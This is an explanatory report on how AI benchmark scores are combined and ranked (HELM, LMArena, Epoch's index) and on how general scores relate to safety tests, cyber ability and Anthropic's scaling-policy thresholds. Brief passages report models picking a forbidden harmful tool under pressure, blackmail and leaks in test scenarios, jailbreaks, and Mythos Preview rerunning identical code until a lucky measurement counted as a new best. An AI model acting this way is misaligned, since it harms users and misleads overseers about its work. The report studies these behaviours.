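- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It always produces a consistent ranking of all the models.
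- If every measure puts one model above another, the ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the measures order those two.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Mean win rate breaks the fourth condition. Pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it wins on more measures, meets the fourth condition but can break the second. It does so for three models in HELM's results on formal logic questions, if faster and shorter answers count as better.

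| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Ranking the models by majority therefore produces a cycle, with no best model.

Logic is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such circles and found them in 51 subjects, but a search for examples doesn't measure how common they are. Across all the combinations of models and measures they tested, pairwise majority gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orders.

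Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of orders, but real measures may never produce the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for pairwise majority to meet Arrow's other requirements, though the first two also require an odd number of measures.

- The models can stand in a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
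- Any group of models splits into two blocks that no measure mixes together.
- Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. When every measure was a form of accuracy, the first condition alone held in all subjects for 99% of combinations. With speed or length included, the figure fell to 33%. HELM's four accuracy measures are easy to combine because they are nearly the same measure. They all check whether an answer matches the correct one, and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. The Human Development Index has the same redundancy problem.

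Results from OpenML, another collection of machine-learning data, were less clear. Only four of 80 data sets met any of the conditions, though 40 gave a consistent order anyway, and on another 21, one model beat all the others. For the remaining cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, which seems to reflect the results better than an exact ranking.

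Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But someone has to decide that a point on one test is worth a point on another. If the programming test's scale made gaps more than 1.5 times as wide, Birch would lead Alder on the mean, even though each test would still rank the two in the same order.

Both kinds of rule become less stable as the tests disagree more about the order of models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to argue this for rules that combine orders. Their research group, Social Foundations of Computation, reports results for seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine orders. The more the tests in a benchmark disagreed, the more its overall ranking moved after changes that should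 not matter, such as adding weak models. Foster and colleagues had found much the same with country indices. Adding a test of a neglected ability makes a benchmark more informative but probably also makes its ranking less stable.

### Why HELM went back to averages

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) combines tests marked in different ways, such as the share of exactly correct answers for some and similarity to a reference translation for another. HELM's designers thought an average of such different quantities had no clear meaning. They chose win rates, which work on any scale, while acknowledging that a win rate means nothing apart from the list of models used to calculate it.

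In March 2025, HELM switched from ranking models by mean win rate to ranking them by mean score. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), which ranked 22 models on five tests, dropped the win rate because it depends on which models are in the comparison and because small changes in scores can invert ranks. The second problem is worst where scores are close together. If a model gains one percentage point on one of the five tests and passes four rivals there, its mean win rate rises by (4/21)/5, or nearly 0.04. Its mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by only 0.002.

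The new tests also made averaging easier to defend. Four gave an accuracy between 0 and 1, and HELM rescaled the fifth, a rating from 1 to 10, to the same range.

Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. Claude was best on two of the five tests, while Gemini led overall mainly because it scored high on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The 0.005 gap between their averages equals a gap of 0.025 on a single test, or about 25 of the 1,000 mathematics problems. With the mean, a model's score no longer depended on the other models on the list, but a good result on one test could now decide first place.

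Readers can no longer use HELM to see how either rule would order the newest models. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations.

### How many tests a developer has to rig

A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests this would take under four rules. It assumes that the model gets full marks on every test it trains on and loses nothing on the others, and that its rivals stay the same. The calculation covers each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks. The table gives the number of tests the median model would need to train on to reach first place.

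| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is among the least robust rules because a big gain on a few tests counts in full. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 subjects must gain 570 points in total to catch up. If it scores 50 on each of its 12 worst subjects, raising those scores to 100 is enough to overtake the leader. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes top on half the tests at least ties with every rival, so no model needs to come top on more than 29 subjects or 12 tasks to do so.

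Mean win rate is harder to rig because it ignores the size of a win. A middling model already beats about half its rivals on a typical test, so coming first raises its win rate on that test by only about 0.5. If the leader's mean win rate is 0.95, the middling model must come first on roughly 90% of the tests to close the 0.45 gap.

Few developers would try to rig a leaderboard for a middling model, though, and mean win rate has a smaller advantage for strong ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could reach first place by training on five tests or fewer under the mean, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under the mean and one under each of the other two rules, which must be the model already in first place, since it needs no training.

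Gordienko and colleagues point out that assuming full marks favours the developer, since leaked questions may help only partly. The assumption probably favours the developer more under the mean than under the win rate. If training raised the weak subjects in the example from 50 to 75 instead of 100, the model would have to improve in 23 of them to catch up on the mean. But a score of 75 might still beat every rival, in which case the number of subjects needed under mean win rate would not change.

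When models are ranked by mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to rig is very hard in the worst case. This offers little protection in practice, since the researchers computed exact answers for both benchmarks with ordinary optimisation software.

They also kept the list of models fixed, so they left out an attack that works only on rules like mean win rate. Birch's developer could create and submit Dogwood and Elm to put Birch in first place without improving it. Anyone who picks mean win rate because it is hard to rig should also control who can add models.

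### How LMArena turns votes into a score

On LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each AI model a single score and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score)))

This is the curve Epoch uses for its index, with the opponent's score in place of the benchmark's difficulty. LMArena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), the published method gives a vote more weight if LMArena seldom chose that pair of models, so that all pairs have equal influence.

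When all pairs of models count equally, Bradley-Terry scores put models in the same order as their average win rates against the others, so the scores have the same weakness as HELM's old rule. If a third of LMArena's users judged models by mathematics, a third by programming and a third by document work, Birch would overtake Alder when Dogwood and Elm joined.

It isn't clear how often this happens with real data. *Better than Average* (2021), which recommends Bradley-Terry scores for language-processing systems, looked for cases where adding a third system changed the order of two others. It found none with more than ten test questions, but that result may not hold for LMArena, which lists far more than three models.

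### When users want different things

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that all users share one ranking, apart from chance variation in their votes. Haghtalab and colleagues use two invented populations ranking six AI models, a to f, to show what this assumption can hide. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. The second has ten equal groups with ten different orders, arranged so that in every pair the model earlier in the alphabet still wins by 60 to 40.

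The votes look the same in both populations, so LMArena's method would rank the models from a to f in each. If each user tries the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite. In the first, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, and moving f into the top three would give them their favourite.

The researchers propose a standard called local stability. For a top three, no more than a third of users may prefer the same excluded model to all three. For a top ten, the limit is a tenth. In the first population, a top three of a, b and c fails the standard because 40% of users prefer f to all three.

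No recalculation of single votes could fix this, because single votes can't distinguish the two populations. The proposed method therefore asks each user for several comparisons, and for more when the list is longer. Its proven guarantee is weak, because the limit it sets for a selected group of models is slightly more than 16 times the ideal one. For a top ten, that limit is above 100% of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking could fail to meet the standard.

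Separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompt would be simpler. They help when users disagree because their tasks differ, but they help less when two people want different answers to the same question, one short and one thorough, for example.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A high place on LMArena became valuable to developers, and, as with the Doing Business ranking, those being ranked had some control over what went into it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

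Publishing the best of several results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the best one is ordinary product development. New votes on the released version would remove the inflation due to luck, but not the advantage of having tried 27 versions on LMArena's voters and kept the one they liked most, whether or not other users would agree.

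Private tests also give a company more of the users' prompts and votes to learn from. By the study's estimates, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all LMArena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues varied its share of a model's training data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is good evidence that a developer can train for LMArena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how much of any company's rank came from doing so.

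Another complaint was that LMArena had quietly stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores use shared opponents to compare models that were never paired directly, so removing models weakens these indirect comparisons. Of the models removed without notice, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on LMArena, as they disclose in the paper. They began the study after noticing in November 2024 that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than competing models. The next month, LMArena published a policy promising consistent sampling, but the researchers kept seeing differences. Their connection to Cohere is a reason to check their estimates, though the main remedy they propose would also apply to Cohere. They want LMArena to publish every score permanently,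 including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

According to Haghtalab and colleagues, LMArena calculates an interval around each model's score and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap. Showing ties discourages readers from making too much of small gaps, a concern that was one of HELM's reasons for giving up win rates. The intervals do not correct for selective publication, because the interval around the best of 27 results is centred on a score that is too high.

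## General scores compared with safety tests and cyber tests

A general score summarises how well a model does tasks. It would also help predict safety if models with higher scores were consistently safer, or consistently more dangerous. Since 2024, researchers have checked this by correlating general scores with dozens of safety tests. The results depend heavily on whether a test measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

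### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

They tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as a capability score. They then scored the same models on safety benchmarks, flipping scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. The last column below applies the formula for reversed pairs to their results.

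| Safety benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability | Pairs in which the more capable model looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 81% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 81% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.62 | 72% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 61% |
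| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in manipulative prompts | −0.31 | 39% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 | 37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 26% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | 16% |

Across 26 models, two unrelated measures have a rank correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 only about 5% of the time. The correlations for the two bias tests and the jailbreak test are between those values, so they are compatible with no relationship. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability. The amount of computation used in training predicted many of the scores about as well as capability did.

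Some safety tests use a scoring formula that also rewards capability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident, but its score is better, at 0.10. Among chat models, Brier results had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

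### Objections to the labels

Ren and colleagues judged their results against the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.675. That standard is too low, because a typical capability benchmark correlates at about 0.84 with a general score that explains 70.8% of the variance. ETHICS and TruthfulQA nearly reach that level, so they behave like capability tests. Chatbot Arena follows capability much less closely, but Ren and colleagues still classed it as highly liable to safetywashing.

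A property can also matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, and argue that safety researchers should work on other problems because this one will probably shrink by itself. That may be good advice on what to research, but finding out how often a particular model repeats misconceptions still requires testing it.

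The figure of around half also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included the science test GPQA because its designers intended it for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. When such an experiment compares several ways of supervising the same model, it doesn't matter that stronger models score higher. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop rules like holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

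They also warn that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality, because a test that gave out scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

### Ability and behaviour

The WMDP and ETHICS results both reflect the fact that more capable models know more, although they look like opposites. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scale so that ignorance counted as safe. Without the reversal, the correlation between the general score and the cybersecurity score would be 0.86, so the general score was a fairly good guide to dangerous knowledge among these models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful for causing harm.

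Behaviour is harder to predict from a general score. Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with general capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. But they wanted researchers to check each test for this correlation instead of relying on the distinction.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a task and two tools that can both complete it, one safe and one that the instructions warn against. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the model comes under pressure, for example from a deadline. The harmful tool takes no more skill to use, so the choice between them reflects how the model tends to behave rather than its ability. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name,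 although its description and the warnings stayed the same. General capability had little relation to how often models chose the harmful tool.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Their general score, the average of two knowledge tests, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, but its relation to safe behaviour depended on which models were in the sample.

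| Outcome | Original 21 models | Larger sample | Pairs in which the model with more knowledge is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) | 45% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 (41 models) | 62% |

The correlation was only 0.07 among the 19 models added later, so they did not show the pattern in the first result, where more capable models seemed to behave worse. The developer was more informative. After adjusting for knowledge, it accounted for about a third of the variation in safety ranks on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test, while a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12%. These shares are rough because most developers had only a few models in the sample.

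Some tests mix ability with behaviour. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well by refusing the tasks or by being unable to do them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models. On R-Judge, where models must pick out unsafe records of agents' actions, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Such mistakes barely lower R-Judge's main score. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

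### Safety tests that disagree with one another

Safety tests often disagree with one another, which makes it hard to combine them into a general safety score alongside the capability score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Capability tests on different subjects mostly correlated as strongly as those on the same subject. Safety tests with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, and more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

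Sharing a way of marking answers, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, affected the correlation between two tests about twice as much as sharing a label.

Calling BBQ a bias test is misleading. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

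Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones. An average of the two scores could therefore be the same for an overcautious model and a permissive one. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that weakly correlated tests are bad. The Apgar score that doctors give newborns adds up five signs, which needn't correlate for the total to be useful. A safety score built this way would depend on a judgment about what matters, as the HDI does, and couldn't be read as an estimate of one underlying quality.

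Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang and colleagues first saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### A separate index for cyber ability

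Hacking is an ability, so a general score should track hacking skill more closely than it tracks behaviour. However, the general ECI's pool contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so it is not built to measure hacking. For the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted the scale using both general and cyber tests, then followed the same procedure as for software engineering and mathematics. Some models, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have only a Cyber ECI score.

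Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model's cyber abilities dangerous. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch scales the cyber index to rise at the same pace as its general index, recently about 14 points a year, so seven months is worth roughly 8 points. That is more than the 5.4 points that separated first place from tenth on the general index in September.

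The sceptics had relied partly on results for the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid a difference between the two models that newer, harder tests revealed.

Most of the benchmarks in the cyber index measure how well a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Finding vulnerabilities is a separate ability, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public test of it. At 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

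Epoch's analysis is good evidence of a jump in the ability to build cyberattacks, but it compares Mythos Preview's cyber results with those of earlier models, not with the model's own general capability. Anthropic calculates a version of the ECI from its internal tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the Mythos models are above the earlier trend on that index too. Some of the cyber jump may therefore have been part of a general jump in capability.

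### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Two later models allow a more direct comparison because they scored almost the same on Anthropic's index. Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of six AI research tasks, about the same on one and worse on two. Anthropic ran the cyber tests below with its safeguards switched off.

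| Cyber result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete attacks | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

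Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses but much worse at exploiting them. The two models' scores on a cyber index could be close or far apart, depending on how many tests of each kind the index included.

Anthropic says that it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks and that the model's cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. That fits the comparison with Opus 4.8, which was weaker both in general and on every cyber test in the table. But general improvement doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much better than Opus 5 at attacks, since their general scores were about the same. Mythos 5 may have a skill specific to this work, or it may be the stronger model overall. The second explanation remains possible because the 95% intervals on the index overlap, running from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5.

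Even when general and cyber ability rise together, the general score may poorly predict the size of the cyber gain. Opus 5 scored about 4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch's general index, but it completed 99 attacks on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. One reason could be that a complete attack requires every step to succeed. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 70% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 35%. ExploitBench also scores partial progress out of 16, and the average on that measure rose less sharply, from 5.6 to 10.1.

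By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged an earlier version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended simulated computer networks. These networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody defends them during the test, so attacking them may require less of the skill that Opus 5 lacks.

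In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, including Mythos 5. Opus 5 gave more accurate answers overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often, so even accuracy and honesty don't always improve together.

### Abilities that no component measures

A general score can be misleading about a specific ability because the two are only loosely related. Even the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI often rank models differently from the ECI, but a model that improves on one of them also gains at least a little on the ECI.

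An ability that no component test measures can change without affecting the score. If a developer trained a model specifically to break into computers and its other abilities stayed the same, an index without cyber tests would give it the same score as before. The score may have predicted hacking skill well among earlier models, whose abilities all improved together, but it would understate the hacking skill of this model, where people most need an accurate estimate.

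Adding a single cyber test to a general score would hardly help it reflect gains in hacking. Suppose one of 40 equally informative benchmarks tests hacking, and a model improves on that benchmark alone to the level expected of a model 10 points stronger. Its general score would rise by 0.25 points, while a separate cyber score would rise by the full 10. For comparison, the interval around Opus 5's score on Anthropic's index, which also uses 40 benchmarks, is more than 9 points wide.

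The same problem arises when a developer makes a model safer by removing an ability. Researchers use WMDP to check whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge but kept the rest of its knowledge. If it has, the model is less dangerous, but its general score barely changes. If many developers did this, the strong correlation that Ren and colleagues found between general capability and hazardous knowledge would probably weaken.

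## Anthropic's use of an overall score in safety decisions

Anthropic uses overall capability in two kinds of safety decisions. It tracks a composite score over time to see whether AI is speeding up AI research, and it uses a model's overall strength to decide which safeguards and tests the model needs.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The concern is that AI models could help build better models, which would then help even more. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace.

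Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch's index in April 2026 to measure the pace of progress. It appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, and the index can't separate that from the effect of more staff or more computing power. Anthropic therefore uses it mainly to rule the threshold out, because AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated. If it has, someone has to investigate why.

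Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, uses item response theory. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, so the scores cannot be compared with Epoch's. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

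This method probably makes the intervals too narrow. Any two of the random samples share most of their benchmarks, so they give similar results. For a score that behaves like an average, the variance between such samples is (1 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.25 times the variance between new sets of similar benchmarks. The standard deviation is therefore half as large as it should be for estimating how a model would do on new tests. With that corrected, the interval around Claude Mythos 5's score would be about 16 points wide instead of 8. Comparisons between two Claude models are more precise than this suggests, because their scores share some of the error.

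### Measuring the bend

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its own models' scores against time, using each model's strongest setting and leaving out models that didn't set a new record. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits one line up to that model and another from it onward, and divides the second slope by the first to get the slope ratio. Anthropic tried the three models before Mythos Preview as breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, lists the slopes that give the lowest and highest ratios.

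| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio is so high with Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint because the second line then depends on just two models, released about two months apart. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the slope would be too high by 18 points a year and the ratio by more than 1. With Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the same error would change the ratio by only about 0.5. All the ratios indicate that progress sped up, but only some indicate that its pace at least doubled.

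Anthropic acknowledged that few of its benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Its main concern was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable choice could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it already tracked, and acknowledged that this was also a choice. When it removed groups of benchmarks and models to test the result, the bend remained but its size varied considerably. The ratio also depends on the scale being linear, which is as uncertain here as it is for Epoch's index.

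### Why Anthropic didn't attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The most direct was that the people behind the main advances said in interviews that AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail, but readers of the system card cannot check this evidence because publishing the details would reveal Anthropic's research.

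Another reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, so the bend in the index couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct, but it also makes the index less useful for ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold. A steady trend would show only that earlier models had not accelerated progress, and the newest model might already be doing so.

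Anthropic also argued that faster work by individuals doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because testing ideas takes computing power as well as researchers. In a staff survey, respondents estimated on average that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, and a fortyfold gain doubles it, then the power is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

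Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic noted that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience, rather than on these arguments, when it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Staff used the model every day, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

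In one of the system card's examples of the model's limits, Mythos Preview had to make a program faster. It ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, until it got a lucky measurement to record as a new best. Anthropic's automated research tasks did not help with the decision, because the model already exceeded the best human results on them. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

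The index therefore led to an investigation but did not decide the outcome. That role is sensible because the index's result can more than double when the breakpoint moves by one model.

### From a jump to a change of slope

The next model, Opus 4.7, was close to the old trend. Anthropic put it about 1 point above the line fitted through Opus 4.6 and earlier models, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7's score is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up research, because Opus is Anthropic's cheaper series of models and much of the work on Opus 4.7 probably came before Mythos Preview was available.

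In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic did not count Opus 5's slightly higher score in July as an advance, so it left the model out of the slope calculation. Including Opus 5 would probably have made progress look slower, not faster, because a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is only 6 or 7 points a year.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, agreed that the model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but complained that every test of autonomous research was saturated and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead. In September, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and again found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

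Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had previously described the rise in its index as a single jump, but with Mythos 5.2 thought that a change of slope fit better. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated calculations.

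A single jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart at first. After a single jump, later models' scores rise at the old rate. If the slope has doubled, the gap between their scores and the old trend grows by 13.6 points a year, or about 1.1 points a month. By late July the scores predicted by the two explanations differed by about 4 points, half the width of the interval around Mythos 5's score. By November they differed by about 8. Detecting a doubling with an index this uncertain takes roughly half a year of new models, but Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop.

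The Mythos 5.2 system card concluded that Anthropic had not met the acceleration threshold. The next day, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects enough acceleration, and Anthropic based the determination in the S-1 on the models it expected to build.

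thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. He points out that an estimate of 1.88 can't rule out a true value above 2, and that METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He is right that the index couldn't rule the threshold out, and the share of results above 2 would be even larger if the interval is too narrow for the reason given earlier. But the index includes acceleration from every cause, so 32 results out of 100 don't amount to a 32% chance that AI had doubled the pace. METR's estimate is closer to what the threshold is about, although it refers to a newer internal model and not to Mythos 5.2.

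METR's figure also casts doubt on Anthropic's reasoning in April. Anthropic's figures imply that the speed-up in progress equals the gain in researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.19, so a speed-up of 1.9 times would require AI to make researchers about 30 times as productive. It is more likely that Anthropic had underestimated how much productivity gains speed up progress, or that METR's estimate was too high, although productivity could have risen that much in seven months.

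### Presuming that a stronger model is dangerous

Anthropic uses overall capability to decide on safeguards. Its policy has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it was difficult to be sure whether Claude Sonnet 5 had reached this threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway because Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than models that already had them, such as Sonnet 4.6. It gave the same reason for Opus 5.

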